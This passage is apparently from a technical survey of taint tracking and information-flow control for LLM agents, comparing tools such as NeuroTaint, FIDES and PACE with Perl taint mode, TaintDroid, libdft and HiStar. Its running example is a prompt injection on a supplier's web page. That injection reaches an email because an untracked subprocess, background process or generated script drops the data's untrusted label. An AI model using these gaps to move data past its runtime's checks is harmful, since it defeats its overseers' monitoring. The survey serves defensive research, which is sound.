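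Two of RTBAS's assumptions matter for subprocesses. It treats a region without a label as public and trusted, the opposite of what Siddiqui and colleagues recommend. It also assumes that every tool follows the policy internally. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. A user who sends themselves a message and reads it back removes its secrecy label without any authorised declassification. A better screener wouldn't prevent this, because the label is lost in the tools and not through an error by the model.

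### Measuring influence inside the model

A third approach keeps the original answer and estimates which inputs influenced it. GIF makes tiny changes to the numerical representation of a passage and calculates how much they shift the model's probabilities for the next token. In an example from Štorek and colleagues, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF estimates 82 bits of flow into the recommendation from the injected instruction and 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria. Štorek and colleagues prove that the measure doesn't undercount the flow from very small changes.

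GIF also separated successful attacks from harmless runs on AgentDojo better than a reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GIF scored 0.75 and attention 0.56, averaged over six models, when each method was limited to five tokens. With fifty tokens, the scores were 0.91 and 0.84. Attention is therefore a weak guide when it is limited to a few tokens. This makes RTBAS's guesses worse but doesn't affect its masking guarantee.

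Xu and colleagues found a serious weakness in sensitivity measures like GIF's. Their signal contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token the model produced. If an untrusted page makes the model 99% certain of answering "yes", the factor is 0.01, and the page seems to have had almost no influence even though it decided the answer. Such high certainty is common. In one out of five outputs from Qwen3-8B, less than 1% of the probability was left for other tokens.

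Sightline, the paper's own tool, reads the attention from a single pass over the recorded call and learns from labeled examples which attention reflects real use. It sets its threshold to miss about 1% of true flows, and at that setting it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary taint labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them and let no attack through.

The 1% figure is an average over calls that resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker has a strong incentive to write text that doesn't resemble them. Because Sightline doesn't regenerate the answer, each missed flow leaves attacker-influenced text with a trusted label. A runtime shouldn't rely on this method alone to approve payments, but it could reasonably use it to decide which actions a user should look at first.

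### Reconstructing flows from the log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines the log of an agent's run afterwards and tries to work out which sources reached which sinks, rather than assigning a label to each model output. The paper keeps the distinction between explicit and implicit flows, and counts reworded content as explicit. It adds a third class, **asynchronous** flows, in which the source and sink are in different sessions or the data passes through long-term memory between them.

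NeuroTaint begins with a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments, session and taint labels. Each edge records a flow from one call to another, the kind of evidence for that flow and a confidence score. When the agent saves text to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it. If the agent retrieves the text days later, NeuroTaint restores the labels and connects the new session to the old source.

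At each sink, it compares the arguments with every source that the graph connects to that sink. It tries four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does a random marker that NeuroTaint appended to the source text reappear?
2. Do the two texts share a long enough sequence?
3. Are they similar in meaning? A small model turns each text into a vector, and NeuroTaint computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
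4. Is any single part of the source similar in meaning? One planted paragraph has little effect on the vector of a long page, so NeuroTaint also compares the page piece by piece.

The first test can't be run on an ordinary log, because NeuroTaint must add the marker while the agent is running. The second test would catch the supplier's address, which appears unchanged in both the page and the email.

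If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and checks whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, it reports an implicit flow. This could catch the earlier case in which a web page leads the agent to pick the complaints contact from a trusted address book.

However, NeuroTaint shows both versions of the history to a judge model and has it predict what the agent would have done, rather than rerunning the agent. The confidence score is the judge's own estimate, and the original history still contains the attacker's text, which could be written to mislead the judge as well as the agent.

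The test also removes only one source at a time. If two pages carry the same instruction, the agent would probably still act with either one removed, so neither would appear responsible. Xu and colleagues tested a similar removal method on duplicated content. It scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, while Sightline scored at least 0.99. Duplication isn't a problem for permissive propagation, because an answer regenerated from a trusted document is trusted even if an untrusted document says the same thing.

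### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data reaches or influences the sink in half of them. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the researchers' version of FIDES. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real flows found. The counts below add up the paper's results for each class.

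| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Asynchronous flow | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The asynchronous result is the most convincing because it has a clear explanation. Unlike the baseline, NeuroTaint saves its labels between sessions. Most of the explicit flows NeuroTaint missed had been paraphrased several times.

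The comparison with FIDES is less informative. The baseline mainly checks whether a known path leads from a source to a sink, and it raised no alarms in four of the frameworks. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. A runtime that joined every label in the conversation would behave much more like a detector that flags everything, catching nearly every flow within a session and raising many false alarms.

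There are also reasons to doubt NeuroTaint's own score. It wrongly flagged all fourteen scenarios in which the sink text was on the same topic as an untrusted source but not derived from it. Two texts can have similar meanings without one having caused the other. The paper also mentions a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these are the benchmark's scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the detector's settings depended on the right answer, which partly explains the low number of false alarms.

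Two NeuroTaint authors reviewed all the scenarios and finalized the labels before comparing the detectors. This is good practice, but it doesn't replace an outside test. NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks by other researchers. However, these benchmarks test whether an action was unsafe, so they can't show whether NeuroTaint traces flows better.

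The main results come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, a weak model by current standards. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547. Stronger models often refuse the attack before it reaches the sink, but the benchmark still counts the scenario as a flow, so this figure reflects both attacks the model refused and flows the detector missed.

Even if NeuroTaint made no mistakes, it would report the supplier email only after the agent had sent it. It also needs the log to contain the relevant events. If a single routine fetches pages, reads memory and sends data, but the log shows only the call to that routine, Cai and colleagues suggest that a person assign the whole routine a cautious label.

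### Known and unknown inputs

Even if the model is opaque, the runtime can track what the model reads. If the inputs have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, then their join, ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, is a safe label for anything the model could compute from them. The difficulty is determining how far below the join a label can go without missing a flow. If no method for choosing a lower label is reliable enough, the runtime can always use the join, which causes more interruptions.

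With a subprocess, the join may be wrong. Suppose the runtime starts the converter in step 3 with a command labeled T and has no record that the converter reads notes.txt. Every recorded input is trusted, so the runtime computes T ⊔ T = T for table.csv. The correct label is T ⊔ U = U. The runtime misses the flow even though it applies the rule correctly, because the rule is sound only if the list of inputs is complete.

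None of the methods that make labels more precise can fix this. Permissive propagation would keep the text of table.csv when it regenerates an answer from trusted messages, so the forged address would be labeled T. RTBAS would not mask it. NeuroTaint might still detect that the address matches the supplier's page, but only if the log contains the fetch and the graph still connects that fetch to the email.

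## Why does data lose its label in a subprocess the runtime does not monitor?

Data can lose its label because a subprocess, unlike a language model, gathers its own inputs, or because it leaves its results in places the runtime never checks.

### The soundness condition

Let f be a program and o anything it produces, such as printed text, a file or a network message. Label tracking is sound for f if every output o satisfies

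⊔ { label(x) : f read x } ⊑ label(o)

The label of each output must be at least as restrictive as the join of the labels of everything f read. That includes data files, f's own code, the libraries it loaded, its settings and whatever other programs passed to it. If a web page influenced the text of a script, the script's output is untrusted even if the script reads nothing else.

The label a program's output needs doesn't depend on what the program does with its inputs. A program that sorts its input and one that encrypts the same input need the same output label. The runtime therefore needs complete lists of the program's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't have to follow the computation inside the program.

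The rule of Costa and colleagues takes these lists from R(f) and W(f), the declared sets of items that a tool may read and write. Let R\*(f) and W\*(f) stand for the items that f actually reads and writes in one particular run. To give safe labels reliably, the rule needs

R\*(f) ⊆ R(f) and W\*(f) ⊆ W(f)

A **hidden input** is something f reads that is neither among its arguments nor in R(f). A **hidden effect** is something f writes or sends that is neither in its returned output nor in W(f). A hidden input makes the computed label wrong only when the input is more restricted than everything the runtime recorded. If a program reads an extra file that is trusted and public, the label is still right.

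Declaring too much in R(f) is safe because extra inputs can only raise the label, but declaring too much in W(f) can be unsafe because the rule replaces the label of every item in W(f). If a program might write ten files and writes only one, the other nine keep their old contents but get a new label, which may be too low. If the runtime has no record of which files changed, it has to join the new label with each file's old one. This matters for shell commands, since almost any file could belong to both sets.

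The runtime normally has only the text of a shell command, any input it passed to the command, and the output that came back. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), which looks for a way to let a compiler use a file that a coding agent must not read, points out that matching a command's text doesn't control which files a program opens. The command "make", which builds software from source code, names no files but may open hundreds.

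Even the file names in a command only partly help the runtime track labels. If the model writes "convert notes.txt table.csv" in a clean context, the argument *notes.txt* is trusted text, but the file itself contains text from a stranger. The runtime could look up the label of every file it recognises by name in a command. This would work here, but it would miss any further inputs listed in a program's settings file.

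Zheng, Wu and colleagues group application-level label tracking, including FIDES, with ordinary tool-call filters because both check only the requests that pass through the runtime.

### The converter step by step

Suppose the runtime works like FIDES. It stores the supplier's page in a variable, keeps a label for each file it tracks, and treats a file with no label as trusted. The policy again requires a trusted recipient.

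| Step | What the runtime records | Label it assigns | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the page | The page text, in a variable | page text: U | U |
| 2. Write notes.txt | A write from that variable | notes.txt: U | U |
| 3. Run the converter | The command and a printed message | message: T; table.csv: none | message: U; table.csv: U |
| 4. Read table.csv | A read of a file with no label | text read back: T | U |
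| 5. Send the email | A recipient from a trusted context | recipient: T | U |

The email passes the check and goes to whatever address the page supplied. The runtime applied its rules correctly at every step.

In step 3, the runtime did not record the converter's read of notes.txt (a hidden input) or its write of table.csv (a hidden effect). It needs both records to label table.csv U. If it had recorded only the read, it would have labeled the printed message U but left table.csv without a label. If it had recorded only the write, it would have labeled table.csv T.

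At step 4, the missing label disables the check on the recipient. It also stops FIDES from hiding the text of table.csv from the model, because that text appears to be trusted. If the converter copied an injected instruction into the table, the model reads it, and the runtime labels everything the model does next as trusted.

PACT, by Fan, Li and colleagues, keeps a list of sources for each value, but this list loses earlier sources at the same point because the runtime must observe the value entering each tool. After the converter, the list for the address would start with a file. PACT's low default trust for files would still stop this email, but a contract that forbids only data from the web would not.

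Treating local files as trusted is a realistic choice. Microsoft includes a version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The main example in the documentation is an agent that sorts GitHub bug reports, and it labels whatever the read_file tool returns as trusted and private. This is reasonable in the example because the write_file tool is blocked once the context is untrusted, so the agent can't use it to copy text from a bug report into the project's files. But if a developer also gives the agent a shell, a subprocess can write to those files without going through write_file, and read_file could then label text from a bug report as trusted.

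### When a lost label does no harm

The basic planner would still stop this email because it keeps a single label for the whole context, and that label has been U since the agent fetched the page.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support for this design. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the agent updates a context label after every tool result and attaches that label to each new tool call. Its built-in policies so far cover only selected GitHub tools. A single context label suits an agent that runs many shell commands because it does not require the runtime to track data inside each command.

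The protection ends with the session. If the user asks for the email the next morning, the new context starts at T, the runtime finds no label on table.csv, and the email goes out. Cai and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in a memory database and uses it in an operations report three days later, when the first session's labels are gone. Saving labels with the data solves that problem, but it can't help with table.csv, which never had a label.

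A second agent causes the same problem without delay. If the first agent asks it to email "the contact in table.csv", the second agent has its own clean context and treats the file as trusted. The process that reads the file need not be an agent. In a controlled test by Cui and colleagues, an agent influenced another process through a file, and the application's own trace did not record the connection.

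### Sources the runtime never observed

In the supplier example, the runtime observed the web fetch. If a subprocess downloads the page instead, the session may contain no untrusted label, and even the basic planner's context label stays at T.

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's tool server, which now marks files from public projects as untrusted and public. If an agent instead copies one of those projects with a git command in the shell, the files arrive without the labels, and the agent might read a comment planted in them with no warning that it is untrusted.

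Secrets cause a further problem, because a context can be untrusted and still count as public. Many projects keep passwords in a file called .env. In Microsoft's example, reading .env with read_file makes the context private, so the runtime then blocks public comments. But suppose the agent runs the project's tests, the tests load .env, and an error message prints a password. The runtime has recorded only the test command and its output. Unless the developer has labeled the shell's output as private, the confidentiality check will allow the agent to paste the error message into a public comment. This can happen without an attacker, since including an error message in a bug report is normal.

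Developers want protection against this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular projects provide for coding agents, and one rule they quote is "Data read from .env must not reach the network." A program can break that rule within a single tool call by reading the file and sending its contents over the network itself.

Sometimes the program is supposed to read the secret. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* examines a case where the compiler needs a protected source file to build the software, and the agent needs the compiler's output to do its work. Compilers often quote a faulty line in their error messages, so the output can reveal parts of the file to the agent. The paper found mechanisms that could express the access rule, but none that prevented this leak through the build's output.

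Keeping secrets out of the model's context only helps if the subprocess can't read them either. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes HCP, a runtime that stores data behind handles and checks labels when the agent passes a handle from one tool to another. If the agent reads the text in full and passes it on as an ordinary argument, the text loses its label. A stricter setting returns handles that the agent can pass on but can't open. In tests covering 132 conditions, these measures stopped every leak through a handle. Liu limits the claim to callers with no other way to get the text. HCP doesn't control file or network access in the operating system, so a subprocess that can open the original file gives the agent another way to get the text.

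### Channels past the runtime

The table lists the main ways in which data can enter or leave a program without passing through the runtime.

| Channel | Hidden input | Hidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Data, settings, libraries | New or changed files |
| Pipes | Text from another program | Text for another program |
| Environment variables | Keys and settings from the parent process | Settings for child processes |
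| Network | Web pages, software packages | Requests and uploads |
| Databases | Rows from earlier sessions | Rows for later sessions |
| Background processes | Data in memory from earlier calls | Files and messages after the call has returned |
| Generated code | The text that shaped the code | Actions when the code runs later |

A pipe sends one program's output directly to another program. Pipes between programs in the same shell command don't break tracking. The runtime can treat the whole command as one program because the soundness condition doesn't depend on what happens inside it. This doesn't hold for a pipe to a program that was already running, because that program can have other inputs and outputs.

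Environment variables are named settings that a new process normally inherits from its parent. They often hold access keys, and they appear neither in the command nor in any file the program opens. If the runtime has a key in an environment variable, every subprocess gets a copy unless the runtime removes it.

One label per file is too coarse for a database, even when the runtime tracks every read and write, because one file can hold rows from many sources. The file's label must be the join of all the rows' labels, so one row from a web page makes the whole database untrusted. Labeling individual rows requires a tool that records a label with every write, and a program that opens the database directly bypasses that tool.

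Background processes are a problem because of timing. Costa and colleagues' rule updates the labels of W(f) when the tool returns, so the update doesn't cover anything that a process still running writes to a file afterwards. Cui and colleagues point out that a parent process may exit as soon as it has started a detached child, which breaks the application's record of how the two are related. A monitor that only checks at intervals can also miss a process that starts and finishes between two checks.

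Some tools run permanently as separate programs, called servers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server can keep data from one request and use it to answer the next, so its memory is a hidden input. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) deals with this by running every call in a new copy of the tool that contains no earlier data. Tools that keep their state only in memory lose it between calls unless they pass it through storage that the system controls.

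Generated code separates an action from the request that caused it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script containing a git commit and runs it later. A filter that checks tool calls for commits finds a file write and then a command that names the script. The script is also an input to the process that runs it, so if the agent wrote it while following instructions on a web page, the script and everything it produces should be labeled U. But the command that runs it contains only a trusted file name.

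### Default labels for unlabeled output

When a tool returns output without a label, the runtime must treat the output as trusted, give it the label of the tool's arguments, or treat it as untrusted.

Microsoft has used or documented three defaults for unlabeled tools in Agent Framework. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft's May announcement, describes a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label it, and invites opinions on a stricter default. Microsoft's documentation now gives untrusted and public as the default for unlabeled tool output, although it still treats a single piece of unlabeled content as trusted and public. It also says that a tool that declares nothing gets the combined label of its inputs. The documentation leaves unclear whether such a tool gets that combined label or the untrusted default, so a developer should test this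 before relying on either.

The next table compares the defaults and also includes the worst-case label, "untrusted, secret". In every case the command text is trusted and public. The converter's input is public, and the key in the last column is trusted but secret.

| Default | Web text in a file | Web text in an argument | User's own price list | Program prints a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Missed | Missed | Correct | Missed |
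| Label of the arguments | Missed | Correct | Correct | Missed |
| Untrusted, public | Correct | Correct | Needlessly untrusted | Missed |
| Untrusted, secret | Caught, but needlessly secret | Caught, but needlessly secret | Needlessly untrusted and secret | Caught, but needlessly untrusted |

Giving a result the label of the tool's arguments works for a function that uses only what it receives, such as one that summarises a piece of text. For the converter, this rule gives the same wrong label as trusting everything, because the only argument is a command that the model wrote in a clean context. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests refining the rule for existing tools by marking results as untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world and as private if it requires a login. The converter does neither, so its output would still be labelled T.

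The untrusted default stops the supplier email but causes false alarms about the user's own files. Labeling data untrusted and public, which Microsoft calls the secure default, is secure for integrity but is the most permissive choice for secrets, because data labeled "public" can go anywhere. The most cautious label is untrusted and secret. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* uses worst-case labels for the replies of remote tools, which it can't run in a copy of its own, even though this makes the agent less useful.

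Defaults apply only when there is no label, but an outdated label is just as dangerous as a missing one. Suppose the runtime has labeled the user's existing file, table.csv, as T. When the converter overwrites the file, the runtime keeps the old label and does not apply a default. Checking the file against a stored checksum would reveal the change. The runtime could then discard the old label, but it would still have no record of where the new contents came from.

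A default label also cannot stop a subprocess from performing the harmful action itself, such as sending the email or uploading the password, because the label on its printed output comes too late. Preventing that requires confinement, which restricts what the process can reach.

### What declared inputs and outputs can cover

Some runtimes try to avoid hidden inputs and effects by requiring each tool to declare what it reads and writes. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) works out what such declarations can guarantee. PACE checks every tool call just before the call runs. It builds a graph from the declarations rather than trying to carry a label through each transformation, because agents constantly pass data through tools that nobody can inspect.

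The graph grows by fixed rules. Before a call, PACE draws an edge from each argument to a node for the operation, and from there to a node for the effect. After the call, it draws edges from the operation to each returned value and to a new version of every resource that the tool declared it would write. That version gets the combined labels of the call's inputs. If the converter declares both files, and the agent passes the address on as a stored value without retyping it, the supplier example produces this path:

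page → write → notes.txt, version 1 → converter → table.csv, version 1 → read → address → send → email

The page is an untrusted source and sending the email is an unsafe effect, so PACE tries to stop data from flowing from the page to the email. Because the earlier calls have already run, it can only change or block the current one, and in practice it almost always blocks it.

Blocking calls solely because they have a path from an untrusted source is very restrictive. In tests with Qwen-3.8-27B, it reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6% on a sample from AgentDojo, and from 66.7% to zero on a sample from AgentDyn. The version of PACE that Li and colleagues evaluated therefore restores a blocked call when the user's request authorises its effects, which brought completion back up to 67.2% and 33.3%, respectively. Restoring a call leaves its path from the untrusted source intact, so PACE's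 low attack rates are mostly evidence that checking authorisation works, and weaker evidence about how well it tracks data.

The coverage result concerns a chain of influence from some value, through one or more tool calls, to an unsafe effect. Li and colleagues prove that the whole chain appears in the graph before the last call runs, provided that:

- the chain starts at a value to which the runtime gave an identifier;
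- every call reads, writes and returns data only where its declaration allows, and causes no hidden further effects;
- a tool that passes on a value unchanged preserves its identifier;
- each value reaches the next call either as a reference that the runtime holds, or as bytes that the runtime can match to the right identifier;
- every earlier call in the chain has finished, and PACE has recorded its outcome, before the agent proposes the last one.

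They summarize the limits this way: "Hidden input and hidden effect escape the fragment; internal computation does not." The "fragment" is the set of chains that meet the conditions. Internal computation is covered because PACE connects all of a call's declared inputs to all of its declared outputs, whatever the program does in between. The converter could compress the table or translate it into another language, and the path would stay the same. But if the converter reads notes.txt without declaring it, the graph has no edge from notes.txt to the converter, so the path from the page ends at notes.txt.

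The identifiers are necessary because the data itself doesn't reliably show where it came from. Matching values by their bytes merges unrelated values. If the user orders 40 units and the supplier's page lists a price of 40, both values are the text "40", and a tracker that compares bytes can't distinguish which one reached the email. Like ZeptoClaw's text matching, byte comparison also fails when a program changes the format.

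A tracker can also use object identity, attaching a label to the object that holds a value in a program's memory. To send the value to another program, the first program turns it into bytes, and the receiver builds a new object from them. The new object has no connection to the old one or its label. The label can cross a tool boundary only if the runtime sends it separately and the other side returns it with the right piece of data.

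PACE also checks for secrets by searching the text of each proposed call for known protected values, including versions with different capitalisation or spacing and common encodings such as base64. Because this check has the usual weaknesses of text matching, PACE treats a matching argument as suspicious but doesn't add a path to the graph.

Files can also change between the check and the action. Li and colleagues describe a call that reads a shared file and sends it to the network. The file is harmless when PACE checks the call, but a second call writes a secret into it before the first call runs, and the first call then sends the secret. PACE prevents this by numbering versions, so that any recorded change invalidates earlier decisions and the runtime has to check the call again.

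This only works if the resource has versions or PACE can take a fixed copy of it. Otherwise, PACE treats the resource as undefined and refuses the call. Refusing is more sensible than guessing a label, since a wrong guess could let the call through. But it also rules out many resources a shell command might use, such as a live website or a folder that other programs are writing to.

PACE can only refuse what it can identify as undefined. If the converter's declaration lists only a command as its input and a printed message as its output, both are well defined and the call passes this check. The converter still reads notes.txt and writes to table.csv without declaring either. The write bypasses PACE's version numbers, so the runtime has no sign that the file has changed.

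## How did earlier taint trackers treat code they could not see?

The converter problem is much older than agents. Every taint tracker follows data only up to some boundary, such as a library call, a system call or the start of another program, and needs a rule for whatever comes back. Earlier trackers marked the result as clean, marked it as tainted, gave it the labels of the inputs, or blocked the code from running.

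### Perl's taint mode

Perl has had taint checks since 1989. They protect programs that run with more privileges than their users, and scripts that handle web requests. In both cases, a stranger supplies input to a program that has powers the stranger lacks. An agent is in a similar position.

According to Perl's security documentation, a program in taint mode may not use data from outside itself to affect anything else outside itself, at least not by accident. The sources of tainted data are command-line arguments, environment variables, all file input and the results of certain system calls. Perl keeps a label for each value, and an expression containing any tainted value gives a tainted result. Perl stops the program with an error if tainted data reaches a sink, which is a command that starts a shell or changes files, directories or processes.

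Perl can't observe what an external program does, so it refuses to run a command with a tainted argument and treats the output of any command it does run as tainted. The refusal applies even to echo, which only prints its arguments.

A command can be unsafe even when its arguments are clean. The environment variable PATH lists the directories where the system looks for programs, so anyone who controls PATH can make the command "convert" start a different program. Perl therefore refuses to start a command until the script has set PATH to a known list of directories that outsiders can't write to. The check applies even when the command gives the program's full location, because that program might start another one and look it up through PATH. Perl also checks four other environment variables that some shells use.

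If the supplier task were a Perl script, the address from table.csv would be tainted whatever the converter had done, because Perl taints all file input. Perl would block the script from passing the address to a mail program as an argument. Like PACT, it would also block an address from the user's saved contact list.

The script normally clears a label by matching the data against a pattern and taking the part that matched, which is a form of endorsement. The documentation recommends listing the characters to accept, because it is easy to overlook a dangerous one when listing those to reject. Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is sensible, so one that accepts everything also clears the label. A careful pattern can keep characters with a special meaning out of a shell command, but it would not protect the supplier email, because a forged address is as well formed as the real one.

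Perl's checks also have gaps. Perl doesn't check text that a script prints, so tainted text can go into a file or another program's input. Hash keys never carry a taint label. Perl also misses the implicit flow that occurs when a tainted value only decides which of two clean texts the program uses.

Perl's documentation describes Perl's taint mechanism as meant "to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought", and recommends it when the programmer is trustworthy but the users may not be. It is not meant for code by an untrusted author, and a script that an agent wrote after reading a stranger's web page is closer to that case.

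### TaintDroid

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) tracked private data through Android phone apps. Apps at the time ran in an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions one by one. TaintDroid modified the interpreter to store a tag next to each variable that could hold 32 markings, such as "location" or "phone number". When an instruction combines two variables, the result gets the markings of both. CaMeL's interpreter does much the same for an agent's plan.

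The interpreter often calls native code, which is compiled code that runs directly on the processor. Android uses it for mathematics, graphics and much else. TaintDroid lets native code run unmonitored and sets the tags when it returns. The rule depends on the function:

- For 185 functions that work on the interpreter's internals, Enck and colleagues read the code by hand. Only five needed a change.
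- For some others, they wrote a method profile, which is a list of (from, to) pairs such as "from the first parameter to the return value". A profile is a **summary**, a declared statement of how a function passes labels from inputs to outputs.
- Without a profile, TaintDroid gives the return value the union of the arguments' tags.

The last rule works for functions that use only numbers and text. It can fail for functions that use objects, because a function may read a tainted value from data the object refers to, or write one there, and the rule covers neither. Enck and colleagues counted 2,844 of these ordinary native functions in Android's source code, of which 913 used no objects. The other 1,931 might or might not lose labels, and the team wrote profiles for them only as needed. About two-thirds of the functions therefore had no verified rule, on a single platform whose code was all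 available, and an agent with a shell can run a far larger set of programs.

TaintDroid loaded only the native libraries that came with the phone and refused any that apps brought with them. This affected few apps in mid-2010, when about 5% of popular free apps included a native library. The journal version of *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) kept the ban and left third-party libraries to future work. Such a ban would restrict a coding agent much more, since the agent constantly runs programs that nobody has summarised.

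TaintDroid's tags persist after an app exits because it stores one tag per file in the file's attributes, updates the tag when an app writes to the file, and applies it to the data when an app reads the file. Each message between apps also carries a single tag. Separate tags for the values in a message would be more precise, but a malicious receiver could avoid some of them by unpacking the bytes as a different type.

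Using a single tag per message caused serious over-tainting in one case. The number that identifies a SIM card begins with country and network codes, which Android puts into many messages as ordinary settings. The codes tainted each of those messages as a whole, and the taint spread so far that Enck and colleagues stopped treating the number as a taint source for their study of apps.

In the TaintDroid study, Enck and colleagues used 30 popular apps by hand for about 100 minutes. TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections that carried private data, and the researchers judged 37 of them clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, and seven sent the phone's unique ID to their own servers without telling the user.

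The team checked the flagged connections against recorded network traffic and found no false alarms, but they couldn't measure missed flows without the apps' source code. Four of the apps sent the location in a binary format, which a search of the traffic for readable coordinates would have missed. Propagating labels therefore has an advantage over ZeptoClaw's approach of matching text at the sink.

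TaintDroid's overhead was modest. It slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%, used 4.4% more memory and made messages between apps 27% slower. Enck and colleagues reported a 32% slowdown in 2014, after Android had added a compiler that made ordinary apps faster. In 2010, they had suggested that users noticed little delay partly because heavy work, such as drawing web pages, happened in native code that TaintDroid didn't monitor, where labels can also be lost.

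### libdft

A tracker that follows individual processor instructions needs no summary for most library functions, because their instructions run inside the same process. *libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) is a library that does this for ordinary compiled programs without needing their source code. It keeps a tag for every byte of memory and inserts a little code before each instruction that moves or combines data. Copying a byte copies its tag, and adding two values gives the result both tags.

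If a tool built on libdft marked notes.txt as a source, it could follow the supplier's address byte by byte until the converter wrote it to table.csv. It could also distinguish the address from a column heading that the converter added, which a label for the whole file can't do.

libdft doesn't follow instructions inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program gets outside data from the kernel through system calls, which are requests such as "read from this file". libdft has a table with an entry for each of Linux's 344 system calls, recording among other things whether the call writes to the program's memory. By default, it removes the tags from whatever the call writes there.

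Removing tags by default keeps old tags from being applied to new data. If a program asks for the current time and the kernel writes the answer over an old secret, leaving the tag in place would mark the time as secret. But the same default leaves text from a web page untagged unless the tool's builder has registered a function that tags it, so overlooking a source causes under-tainting.

Labels can also disappear inside the process. Kemerlis and colleagues did not have libdft track the registers that processors use for floating-point arithmetic and for handling several values at once, and libdft treats results from these registers as clean. If the converter multiplied the supplier's prices by an exchange rate, the new prices could lose their labels even though the address kept its label.

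A tracker that observes every instruction can still lose taint if one of its propagation rules is incomplete. When a program loads a value from memory, libdft copies the value's tag but not the tag of the index used to find it. A program that uses a lookup table to turn tainted lowercase letters into capitals therefore produces untainted capitals. TaintDroid handles this case correctly because it adds the index's tag to the result.

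libdft also loses the label when data leaves a process, because it keeps the tags in that process's memory. When the converter writes the address to table.csv, the file receives the bytes but no tags, and the tags disappear when the converter exits. A second program reading the file under libdft would then treat the address as clean by default. However, processes that share a region of memory can also share its tags.

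Storing the label in file attributes, as TaintDroid does, would preserve it here. Kemerlis and colleagues mention Taint-Exchange, a libdft-based tool that sends tags along with data between processes and between computers.

Following every instruction makes a program much slower. The table gives the slowdowns Kemerlis and colleagues measured, where 2 means a task took twice as long.

| Program | Slowdown |
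|---|---|
| Command-line tools for archiving, compressing and copying | 1.14 to 6.03 |
| Apache web server and MySQL database | 1.25 to 4.83 |
| Firefox, loading web pages | about 7 to 8 on average |
| Firefox, JavaScript benchmark | about 14 on average |

The slowdown is small for programs that mostly wait for a disk or network but large for those that mostly compute. Kemerlis and colleagues attribute the JavaScript result to the browser translating code while it runs, which interferes with libdft's own translation. They expect large slowdowns in other environments that interpret code. Such slowdowns would hurt coding agents, which spend much of their tool time running tests and short Python programs.

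Summaries can recover some of the speed. *Sdft* (2021) analyses the source code of functions in the standard C library to find which outputs depend on which inputs, and automatically builds a rule for each function. With these rules, tracking ran on average 1.58 times as fast as with a 64-bit version of libdft. So a tracker may use a summary even for code it could follow, because applying one rule per call takes less computation than applying one per instruction.

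### HiStar and Flume

An operating system can track labels without looking inside a program. It labels the whole process and treats everything the process writes as possibly influenced by everything it has read. HiStar, a research operating system from 2006, and Flume, a system for Linux from 2007, work this way.

Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, give a label to every thread, which is a running sequence of instructions within a process, and to every object that a thread can use, such as a file. For a thread with label L_T, an object with label L_O and no special privileges, the main rules are:

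- The thread may read the object only if L_O ⊑ L_T.
- The thread may write to the object only if L_T ⊑ L_O.

A thread must raise its label to L_T ⊔ L_O before it can read something more restricted, and it can't lower the label again without special privileges. The thread's label thus behaves like the basic planner's context label, but it applies to a running program instead of a conversation.

In the supplier example, under these rules, the converter's label must rise from T to U before it can read notes.txt. It can then write only to files labeled U. If table.csv already exists with the label T, the write fails. HiStar fixes a file's label when a program creates the file, so it blocks a bad write where the rule of Costa and colleagues would relabel the file. HiStar therefore never relabels a file that the program didn't change.

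HiStar doesn't raise labels automatically, because the change itself could reveal information to other processes. An ordinary converter has no code to raise its own label, so whoever starts it has to give it the right label in advance.

Zeldovich and colleagues use the HiStar operating system to confine ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. The scanner has to read private files, and it starts many helper programs to decode different file formats. A trusted program of 110 lines starts the scanner with a taint label, which also applies to every helper and prevents them all from using the network or changing the user's files. Only the trusted program may remove the label from the scanner's verdict and show the verdict to the user. If the trusted program is correct, even a scanner that an attacker has taken over can't send the files out through any channel that HiStar controls.

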